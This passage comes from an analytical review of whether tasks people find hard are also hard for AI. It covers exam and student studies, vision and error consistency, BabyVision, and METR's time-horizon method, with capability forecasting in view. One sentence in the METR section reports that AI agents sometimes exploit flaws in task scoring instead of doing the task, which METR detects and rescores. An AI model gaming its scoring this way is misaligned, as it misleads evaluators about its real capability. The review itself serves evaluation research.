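Li, Chen and colleagues also showed each model the questions with their correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. Predicting difficulty is a different ability from solving the questions. For example, a good teacher can predict which problem a class will fail, even though the teacher can solve it.

The models were not good at estimating how difficult students found the questions, with an average correlation of 0.28 between estimated and actual difficulty. Newer models were not reliably better, as GPT-4.1 reached 0.44 and GPT-5 only 0.34. Most models underestimated the difficulty of the questions and gave them nearly the same difficulty rating. Combining the estimates of the 14 best models raised the correlation on SAT maths to 0.66, but adding weaker models lowered it again.

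On average, model failures agreed with student failures almost exactly as well as model estimates did, although the paper describes their agreement as even worse. On the four exams, the mean correlations with student failures were 0.13, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.39 for model failures, and 0.13, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41 for model estimates. Only the better estimators, such as GPT-4.1, had clearly higher correlations than these.

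The models' difficulty estimates were also poor predictors of their own failures. When a model had failed one question and solved another, it had rated the failed one as harder only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Language models simulate students better when given more detailed instructions. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 fraction-subtraction problems to eight model set-ups and compared the answers with those of 536 middle-school students. When they asked for a typical student's answers, the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty ranged from 0.00 to 0.66. They then told the model which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, an imaginary student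 had or lacked. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of imaginary students matched the real class.

This method could help forecasters estimate the human difficulty of tasks that nobody has tried on people, although 15 fraction problems are a small test of it. The prompt told the model which skills to do without, and the model imitated the resulting mistakes, so the results don't show that fractions are hard for the model in the way they are for children.

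### Thousands of models, but no student results

Kordi and colleagues had far better data on models. They used a public leaderboard's results from thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of about 22,000 questions in six datasets, which covered school science, arithmetic, competition maths, advanced academic subjects and reasoning puzzles. Because the leaderboard included many weak models, there should have been few questions that nearly every model answered correctly.

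Most of the correlations with human measures were still near zero. On ARC, a set of school science questions, AI difficulty had only weak positive correlations with school grade, expert ratings and two scales for the type of thinking required. On MMLU-Pro, which covers university-level subjects, most correlations were zero or negative, including −0.28 for answer length. The strongest correlations, with answer length in competition maths and reasoning steps in school arithmetic, did not hold across datasets.

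Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their data support a narrower claim, because none of their human measures is an error rate. School grade mainly records when a topic is taught. A question written for nine-year-olds has a lower grade level than one written for fourteen-year-olds, even if most of the nine-year-olds get theirs wrong and nearly all the fourteen-year-olds get theirs right. Answer length is an even less direct substitute for an error rate. The weak correlations show that these measures predict AI difficulty poorly, but they may predict human difficulty nearly as poorly.

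The same objection applies, though less strongly, to *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *RIDE* gave 35 models 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult maths problems, each with a difficulty level. The weakest model solved 13% of the problems and the strongest solved 95%. AI difficulty, estimated with the Rasch model, had a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with DeepMath's levels and a Kendall's tau of 0.25, so the levels put about 62% of pairs of problems in the same order as AI difficulty did.

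These levels, which the paper calls human-rated, come from a scale that the website Art of Problem Solving uses to compare maths competitions. Researchers have used language models to apply that scale automatically, and no student was tested on the 2,000 problems. Averaging over all the problems at each level should remove much of the noise from individual problems, but in about a quarter of the pairs of levels, models still did better at the level rated harder.

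Li, Xu and colleagues also found that rewording a problem can make it harder for models, though this probably matters much less to people. They collected problems that a model had reworded without changing the reasoning needed. One was a question about left-handed and right-handed players in a table tennis tournament. The new version added formal notation, with R and L for the numbers of players, but the answer was still 36. Qwen2.5-72B solved the original and failed the new version. Across such pairs, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on problems that models had found easy and by 19 on those they had found hard. The researchers didn't test the new versions on people, but someone who can solve the original tournament question should also be able to solve it with R and L.

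### National school tests and the Putnam competition

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) reduces the ceiling effect by using the probability that a model gives each option from A to D. If a model gives the right answer 95% on one question and 60% on another, it answers both correctly, but the second can still be harder for the model. The paper compares the probability of the right answer with the share of students who chose it.

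The researchers tested 18 models with openly available weights on 549 questions in reading, history and economics from NAEP, a national test of American schoolchildren, and on 504 of the Cambridge reading questions. Of eleven groups of questions, the models agreed with students most on 115 Cambridge questions at the lower intermediate level. The correlation there ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model, which is higher than the typical result. Larger models did not agree with students more than smaller ones. On some history questions for ten-year-olds, several models were more confident when the question was harder for the children.

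Agreement was generally better in reading than in history and economics. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models may be more humanlike in understanding a text in front of them than in recalling facts, which fits the poor agreement in medicine. Another explanation they give is that history and economics questions more often included pictures, which the models received only as written descriptions.

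Models also didn't make the same mistakes as people. On an economics question about the most common measure of inflation, many students chose gross domestic product instead of the consumer price index, but even a very small model gave that wrong answer almost no probability. So a question can be hard for people because of a misconception that models don't have.

The Putnam, a very difficult maths competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, gives the sharpest contrast between people and models. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) collected 360 Putnam problems, rated 7 to 9 on the Art of Problem Solving difficulty scale, with the scores of the students who competed. The students' scores followed these ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.80, but the accuracy of the six models was about the same at all three levels.

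A narrow range of difficulty can't fully explain this, since human scores did differ across the same three levels. The choice of models matters more, because all six were small or old and none was trained to reason at length before answering. The same six models did score lower at higher levels on two wider collections of competition problems, which included much easier ones. The study shows that human difficulty no longer predicted how well models scored when they were working near or beyond their limits, but it can't show whether human difficulty would predict the scores of stronger models.

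### Difficulty encoded inside models

Models may contain information about human difficulty that their mistakes and stated estimates don't reveal. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity to predict some property of the text. If the formula also works on new examples, the activity contains information about that property.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of problems. For the AMC, an American school maths competition, the best probe's ranking of new problems had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty estimates based on human competitors' results. For programming problems, where the estimates also came from human results, the best correlation was 0.81. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the estimates came from language models,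 and the best correlation was only 0.58.

Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models encode human difficulty better than AI difficulty. Their comparison can't establish this, because the human and AI difficulty labels are for different sets of problems. Competition problems range from routine to very hard and may contain obvious clues to their level, while school arithmetic problems are all fairly similar. A fair test would use human and AI difficulty labels for the same problems.

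The probe's result of 0.88 shows that a model's internal activity contains enough information to work out what people find hard. The correlation of 0.39 that Li, Chen and colleagues found for SAT maths instead measures how far models actually fail on the questions people find hard. DeepMath allows a more direct comparison. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe could sort DeepMath problems into clear levels of difficulty, but in *RIDE* those levels had a correlation of only 0.34 with the problems that models failed.

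A model can encode human difficulty without being very good at solving the problems. On the AMC problems, the probe's score rose only from 0.82 to 0.89 between the smaller and larger models. The wording of a problem may indicate much of its difficulty, for instance through its topic and vocabulary. Helzerman and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small model that classifies text, to predict difficulty levels from a problem and its written solution. On new problems from the same collection, its prediction was within one level about 90% of the time. On problems from a different collection, it predicted the exact level only 29% to 37% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% on the original collection, so much of what it had learned was specific to that collection.

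There is some evidence that models use the encoded information. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted a small maths model's activity in the direction that the probe associated with easy problems. The model solved more problems, partly because it stopped repeating itself and wrote short programs instead. This shows that the direction affects how the model works, but the model may still fail on different problems than people do.

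Probes could still help with forecasting by estimating how hard tasks are for humans when nobody has timed them. But these estimates wouldn't show whether those tasks will be hard for AI.

### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Human difficulty | AI difficulty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laverghetta and colleagues | Errors of 27 people | Errors of 183 models | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Results of students | Rasch model, 21 models | 0.13 to 0.39 |
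| Kordi and colleagues | Grade, ratings, length, steps | Rasch model, over 4,000 models | Mostly near zero, at most 0.56 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Levels on a competition scale | Rasch model, 35 models | 0.34 |
| Säuberli and colleagues | Share of students correct | Probability of the right answer, 18 models | 0.32 to 0.56 in the best group |
| Helzerman and colleagues | Competition level | Accuracy of 6 models | Near zero on the Putnam |

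None of these studies combines student error rates with results from a large and varied group of models. Li, Chen and colleagues had results from hundreds of students but only 21 models, most of which solved most of the questions. Kordi and colleagues had results from thousands of models but no students. The true correlation may therefore well be higher than most of the figures in the table.

Better human data would probably not raise the correlation of 0.34 between difficulty levels and AI difficulty in *RIDE* to 0.8 or 0.9. On the Putnam, the difficulty levels assigned by experts had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores. If the levels in *RIDE* were equally accurate, and were related to AI difficulty only through real human difficulty, correcting for their errors would raise the correlation to about 0.43.

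Random failures by individual models also don't explain the weak correlations well, because different models behave similarly. Säuberli and colleagues found that the probabilities their 18 models, from four developers, gave to answers were very similar across models but resembled people very little. When Li, Chen and colleagues had models estimate student difficulty, the estimates agreed better with each other than with the students, particularly among the more advanced models. So if several models rank tasks in the same order, that is no evidence that people would rank them the same way.

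Agreement among models is itself useful to forecasters. Kordi and colleagues sorted questions into ten groups by their difficulty for AI, then gave them to the Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate that difficulty. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. When some models can already do a task, their results are probably a better guide to how the next model will do than students' results are, but forecasters have no such guide for a task that every model fails.

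Correlations were as high as 0.93 in 2021 and 0.56 or less in 2025, but this may not reflect a decline over time, because the 2021 study used different questions and deliberately included half-trained models. Models that know more should share fewer of people's gaps in knowledge, but Säuberli and colleagues found no effect of model size. Nobody has yet followed the same questions through several generations of models to see whether the agreement between people and models falls.

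### From exam questions to longer tasks

Exam questions cover a very small part of the range of human difficulty relevant to dangerous capabilities. Most take a few minutes, while breaking into a well-defended network may take an expert weeks. Correlations are lower over a narrow range, so human and AI difficulty could still be strongly related across tasks that take from minutes to months, despite the results above. The results do suggest that human difficulty is an unreliable way to predict which of two tasks AI will master first when people find them about equally hard.

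An exam also scores each answer separately, whereas an agent that misreads a file in the first hour of a project may waste the next ten hours. Agents must choose what to do next, use tools, notice their own errors and decide when they have finished, and multiple-choice questions test almost none of this. Two models with equal exam scores could differ greatly in these skills. We therefore can't infer from a correlation on exam questions whether human completion time predicts success at long tasks.

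Exam data are even less informative about the order in which models become capable in different domains. Each exam has its own test-takers, so a question that 40% of medical students fail isn't comparable to one that 40% of school-leavers fail. Llama 2 7B, the weakest model that Li, Chen and colleagues tested, answered 71% of the medical licensing questions correctly but only 23% of the SAT maths questions. People study medicine for years before taking the licensing exam, while the SAT tests the maths of seventeen-year-olds. A forecaster who ranked the two exams by the education they require would have predicted the wrong order for this model.

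## Images recognised by people and by vision models

Images allow a cleaner comparison between people and AI than exam questions do. Researchers can show people a picture for an exact number of milliseconds and give a model the same picture. Nearly everyone can recognise a chair, so the results depend much less on what each person has studied. In these experiments, models usually do worse on images that people find hard, but people and models often fail on different images.

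### Minimum viewing time

*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured how long people need to see an image to recognise the object in it. The photographs showed 50 kinds of household object and came from two standard collections, ImageNet (pictures from the web) and ObjectNet (pictures people took in their own homes). Each photograph appeared on screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A meaningless pattern then replaced it to disrupt further visual processing, and the viewer chose the object's name from a list of 50. The online experiment produced 200,382 usable judgments of 4,771 images.

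Forty-two people judged each image, seven at each exposure. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which most people named the object correctly. The researchers also counted the wrong answers among all 42 people, which gives a finer scale. An image that everyone recognised at 10 seconds and nobody recognised at any shorter exposure would score 35.

This score measures how quickly people recognise an image, not whether they can recognise it at all. When 12 people saw 200 of the images in a laboratory, their accuracy at 10 seconds was close to 100%. At 17 milliseconds, they did only half as well as the online participants, probably because many home monitors display such brief images for about twice as long as intended.

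Most models were much less accurate on images that people needed longer to recognise. Overall scores hid this, because nearly 90% of a typical score came from images that people find easy.

Human difficulty also gave some indication of the order in which a model learned. Mayo and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, learned to recognise images later in training if people needed to view them for longer. Tiny changes to the pixels also fooled it more easily on those images. But the relationship was loose. Combining three such measures put images in the right group (short, medium or long viewing time) only 47.7% of the time.

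The researchers also compared small and large versions of the same models by the gap between their accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet. For people, this gap is close to zero. In most model families, larger versions narrowed the gap on easy images but hardly at all on hard ones. The main exception was CLIP, a family trained on images paired with text. The gap measures how well models cope with an unfamiliar kind of photograph, so larger models may still have become more accurate on hard images even where it didn't narrow.

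Models did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, although people found the two collections about equally hard. This gap is a small example of a domain offset.

### Images built at three levels of difficulty

For *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025), Huang, Ojha and colleagues created images at chosen levels of difficulty instead of measuring the difficulty of existing photographs. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of easy, medium and hard pictures, and the image generator DALL-E 3 generated the pictures from them. The 36,000 pictures covered 100 kinds of animal and object, and varied in ten attributes such as lighting, size and how much of the object was hidden. An easy picture might show a whole dog, and a hard one only its snout and one eye in a pile of leaves.

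Ten people compared pairs of pictures from a sample of 900 and chose the one in each pair that was harder to recognise. The resulting ranking closely matched the intended difficulty levels (Spearman correlation 0.88), although the researchers didn't measure how often people failed to recognise the pictures. Six vision models averaged 83% accuracy on easy pictures, 67% on medium ones and 28% on hard ones.

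Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model that fails an easy picture fails harder ones too. They formed 12,000 sets of three pictures, one from each difficulty level, showing the same kind of object and varying in the same attribute. A model follows the expected pattern on a set if it never gets a harder picture right and an easier one wrong. They report that most models follow the pattern on "around 80-90%" of sets. All 12 models they tested followed it on at least 84% of sets.

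That sounds impressive, but a model would often follow the pattern by chance. Let e, m and h be its accuracy on easy, medium and hard pictures, and suppose that its results within a set are unrelated. It follows the pattern if it solves both the easy and the medium picture, whatever happens on the hard one, or if it fails both the medium and the hard picture, whatever happens on the easy one:

P(pattern) = e × m + (1 − m) × (1 − h)

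ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, solved 77% of easy pictures, 50% of medium ones and 19% of hard ones, which gives a chance figure of 79%. Across the six models with published accuracies, the chance figure ranges from 77% to 85%. Most of the reported result therefore follows from lower average accuracy at harder levels, so it is only weak evidence that a model that fails a particular picture will also fail a harder one.

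Pictures with the same difficulty label also varied widely in how hard they were for models. Models recognised 58% of the pictures labelled hard in which the object's position varied, but only 3% of those in which its size varied, many of which showed tiny objects. People compared only pictures that varied in the same attribute, so the study can't show whether they would also find the tiny objects much harder to recognise.

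Individual judgments of difficulty are noisy too. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) compared people's difficulty ratings with a vision model's estimates. For photographs of ibexes, a kind of wild goat, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with one judge's ratings and 0.44 with another's.

### Error consistency

Average accuracy can fall with human difficulty even if people and models fail on different images. Blur might make photographs harder for both, for example, while people mostly fail on the blurred clocks and a model on the blurred cats. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure agreement on individual images. It starts from the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that their accuracies would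 produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each recognise 80 of the same 100 images. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both to be wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Now suppose they both fail on 10 images, and each fails on 10 more that the other recognises. They disagree on 20 images and agree on 80, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. With the same 80% accuracy, it would be 1 if they failed on the same 20 images, 0 if they shared 4 failures and −0.25 if they shared none.

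Early vision models' errors had very little in common with people's. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Average error consistency was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. As with exam questions, the models agreed with each other far more than with people. Five years later, *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on unusual distortions, found error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models.

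Some recent models agree with people as much as people agree with each other, at least on one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, showed 45 models 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those of ten people. The people recognised 72% of the silhouettes, and 34 models did better. Only four of those models reached 0.49, the average error consistency between two people. They were Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.59, and three versions of GPT-5.

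Athreya and Malladi also show that, for a given model accuracy, error consistency rises with the correlation between whether the model recognises an image and the share of people who recognise it. That correlation was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for SigLIP, an older vision model that recognised more silhouettes.

Human difficulty can predict which images a particular model will fail on, but this may not hold for the next model. Claude Opus 4.7 had an error consistency with people of only 0.33, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.39, although both were slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6. The test used 80 silhouettes, so these figures are imprecise, but they don't suggest that agreement with people rises steadily as models improve.

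### Distorted images graded by human accuracy

Agreement also depends on how hard the images are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an existing set of images with many kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and reduced contrast. The settings for different distortions, such as blur and contrast, aren't directly comparable, so they graded each distortion by how much it reduced human accuracy compared with undistorted images.

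They sorted the distortions into four groups by their effect on people: little or none, moderate, severe, and so extreme that people could only guess. They then compared the moderate and severe groups, using error consistency and a measure of how often two viewers gave the same wrong answer.

The type of model that agreed most with people changed with difficulty. The study compared three types:

- Convolutional networks build up an image from small neighbouring patches. They agreed with people better than vision transformers did on moderate distortions but worse on severe ones. With severe blur or noise, their error consistency with people was close to zero.
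- Vision transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly. They agreed with people least on moderate distortions, despite often being more accurate than the other types.
- Vision-language models learn from images and text together. They agreed with people relatively well at both levels.

A forecaster who had measured agreement only on moderately distorted images would have picked the wrong one of the first two types for severely distorted images. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities could have the same problem, because researchers can compare people and AI on tasks that current models sometimes solve but have to predict how the two will compare on harder ones.

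People also agreed less with each other on severely distorted images. Xu and colleagues suggest that errors depend mainly on the image when distortion is moderate, and more on the viewer when it is severe. Human difficulty may therefore be less well defined for the hardest items, although only about four people saw each distortion.

No model in the study agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. This is consistent with the silhouette results, because Xu and colleagues tested older models, such as CLIP and ResNet, on different images.

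### Simple visual tasks that models fail

Vision involves more than recognising objects, and models have failed at some other visual tasks that people find trivial, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 questions of the kinds found in children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The tasks include following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures and matching an object to its shadow.

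Adults answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and in a smaller pilot study it scored about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. When counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, people were always right, while the best model was right 20.5% of the time.

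Gemini 3 Pro also scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images. It had therefore largely mastered questions that require years of study while it still could not reliably solve children's puzzles, which is the opposite of the order that human difficulty would have predicted.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to models' reliance on language. The exact path of a curve is hard to put into words, and models often lost track of a line where it crossed another. People tend to solve such puzzles by drawing on the page. When the researchers let image generators draw their answers, the results on line tracing and spotting small differences were promising but unreliable.

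Models then improved quickly. In *Kimi K3* (July 2026), Moonshot AI reported BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own Kimi K3. The best score was less than four percentage points below the adult score.

Some of this improvement may come from tools rather than better vision. The July models could write and run Python programs, for example to enlarge part of an image or measure distances in it. On ZeroBench, another set of image questions, access to Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's test of basic visual perception, all five models with reported results scored below 60%. The company gives no human score, so we can't tell how easy people would find the test.

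Vision models were also poor at reading analog clocks in 2026. GPT-5.4, the best model in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, read 50.6% of them correctly, compared with about 90% for people.

Such failures may be one reason agents have short time horizons on visual computer use. A person might need two seconds to see which of two overlapping windows is in front, but a model that can't do this and has no tool to help may fail the whole task.

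## Timed tasks done by experts and by AI agents

The strongest evidence that tasks harder for people are also harder for AI comes from software tasks that both professionals and AI agents have attempted. METR's tasks take people from a second to 30 hours, a far wider range of difficulty than exam questions or photographs cover. Human completion time is a good predictor of which tasks AI agents fail across the whole range, but a poor one among tasks of similar length.

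Many people know this work only as a graph of rising time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through METR's benchmark. The graph shows how fast AI agents are improving, but determining whether human time puts tasks in the right order requires the results for individual tasks.

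### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. The last seven are machine learning research problems, which METR rates at eight hours each.

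METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt the tasks. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, eight times each in the original study and six times in more recent ones. Software scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. METR also looks for attempts where the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and staff rescore those by hand.

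The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability of success is one half. METR finds the values of h and β that make the agent's successes and failures most probable, and reports h. The formula is the same as the IRT formula, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but METR fixes the difficulty beforehand from human times instead of estimating it from the AI results, as IRT does.

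For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the curve predicts success on 86% of 15-minute tasks, 64% of one-hour tasks, 41% of three-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, a ratio typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. The constant-failure-rate model gives a differently shaped curve, but both assume that success depends only on how long a task takes a human.

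### How well human time predicts success

For each task, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the models and compared the result with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounts for 83% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.83), which corresponds to a correlation of −0.91. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the task that takes humans longer would have the lower success rate in about 86% of pairs.

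This correlation is much higher than any of those with student results on whole exams, but METR's tasks also span a much wider range of difficulty. The longest task takes people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, or nearly 17 doublings. The table uses the standard correction for a narrower range to show roughly what correlation to expect over smaller parts of METR's range. It assumes a correlation of 0.90 over the full range, tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the same amount of scatter at every task length.

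| Human time of the tasks | Expected correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | 0.90 | 86% |
| 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.80 | 80% |
| 1 hour to 30 hours | 0.52 | 67% |
| 1 hour to 8 hours | 0.35 | 61% |
| 1 hour to 2 hours | 0.12 | 54% |

If two dangerous tasks each take an expert several hours, a forecaster therefore has little more than a 60% chance of getting their order right. The table also helps explain the exam results. Most exam questions take a few minutes, and over such a narrow range we would expect correlations of about 0.3 even if exam questions followed the same relation as METR's tasks.

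Part of the high correlation may also arise because the short and long tasks are different kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates differ sharply between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. The shorter tasks are single steps from one collection, while the longer tasks come from other collections and usually require an agent to use tools and act repeatedly. Any measure that separated these two groups would correlate with AI success, even if it ranked the tasks within each group at random.

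### Estimating human time from AI results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues estimated task difficulty from AI results alone, by fitting the two-parameter IRT model to results on METR's tasks and four other sets of tasks. They then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with the times people had needed. The comparison gave an R² of 0.81, which can't be a result of building human time into the difficulty estimates. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

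An R² of 0.81 still leaves large errors for individual tasks. If human times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over METR's range, the typical error is about a factor of four. An ordinary two-hour task could be as hard for AI as a typical half-hour task or a typical eight-hour one. Human time is therefore accurate enough to separate tasks that take minutes from tasks that take days, but not tasks that take a morning from tasks that take a full day.

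Gaps in the AI results don't explain these errors. Liu and colleagues had results for only about half of all model-task pairs, but when they discarded half of those results at random, the new difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the original.

They then used the conversion to predict how long humans would take on other tasks, including those in SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had sorted its 500 real software issues into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median predicted time rose from each band to the next.

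On Cybench's security challenges, the R² between predicted and actual human times was only 0.45. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, the predictions would put about 73% of pairs in the right order. However, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the actual time, making them more accurate than those for METR's tasks, where the typical error was a factor of four. The most likely explanation for such small errors alongside a low R² is that most of the challenges took humans fairly similar amounts of time.

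Liu and colleagues narrowed the range by excluding the challenges that no model had solved, although these matter most for predicting what AI will learn to do next. The Cybench result shows that human time is related to AI difficulty among challenges that some model can already solve, but not whether human time also indicates which unsolved challenges models will solve first.

### Tasks of the same length

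METR found that a GPT-5 agent always solved a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed another third. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models, which succeeded or failed at particular tasks much more consistently than task length would suggest. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, all of its attempts at the same task should have ended the same way for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%.

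The same tasks also tend to be hard for different models. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between the results of different models, though task length accounts for some of this. They also note that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a sample that happens to include easy ones raises every model's time horizon. Features of a task other than its length therefore affect how hard it is for AI in general.

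Tasks of one type may share some of this extra difficulty. METR (2026) sorts its current suite of about 230 tasks into roughly 80 families, each with up to 20 similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model splits a task's difficulty into a part that depends on human time, a part shared by the whole family, and a part specific to the task. The family part works like a small domain offset within software engineering. If one task in a family is unexpectedly easy for AI, the others are probably also easier than their human times suggest.

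### Where longer tasks are hardly any harder

To fit its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the time humans need doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that difficulty never falls as human time increases, and fitted the rest of the shape to the data.

The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Improving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models improve, they should start to solve three-minute and 20-minute tasks at nearly the same time.

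To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing ones. Their two versions of the spline did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the straight line and the splines gave nearly the same success rates.

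The flat stretch therefore has little effect on the measured horizons of current models, but a similar one could matter for much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the roughly straight-line relation between human time and AI difficulty should continue beyond the current range. If AI difficulty were also flat between, say, one week and two months of human work, several capabilities in that range could emerge almost together, and human time would not indicate which came first. A steep stretch would instead leave a long gap between the emergence of capabilities whose tasks take humans similar amounts of time.

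A flat stretch can mean that AI difficulty is unpredictable there, or that some other task feature would predict it better than human time does. Timing errors make such a feature hard to find. If METR has recorded a six-hour task as a two-hour one, the task will look unexpectedly hard for AI, whatever its other features.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether resources are limited, whether the problem is new and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones.

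The researchers also read transcripts of failed attempts, 31 by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The agents still seemed to struggle when they got no feedback on whether their approach was working, or when they had to look for information that wasn't in the instructions.

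The order in which capabilities emerge may be predictable even if some tasks are messier than others. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on messier and tidier tasks improved at similar rates. If that continues, success rates on messier tasks will keep lagging by a roughly constant amount, and a forecaster could correct for this by treating those tasks as longer than they are. However, all of METR's original tasks are fairly tidy, because software has to score them. A correction based on them may be too small for work such as breaking into a company network, where defenders respond and mistakes can't always be undone.

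### How good are the human times?

A ranking of tasks by human time is only as accurate as the times, which are least reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the times for 29% of tasks in the whole suite, compared with about 12% in the original study.

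Estimates of how long tasks take people could make human time look like a better or worse predictor of AI performance than it is. Random errors in the estimates weaken the correlation, but an estimator who knows which tasks AI agents have failed may unconsciously rate those tasks as longer, which would strengthen it. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, which matter most for forecasting dangerous capabilities.

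METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its task times. In the original study, people succeeded in 95% of attempts at the tasks under a minute, but in only 51% of attempts at the longer ones. If one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up after six, the recorded time is three hours, so the task looks no harder than one that everybody finishes in that time.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, measured how much such problems affect the results. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individuals changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If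 it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time could be different.

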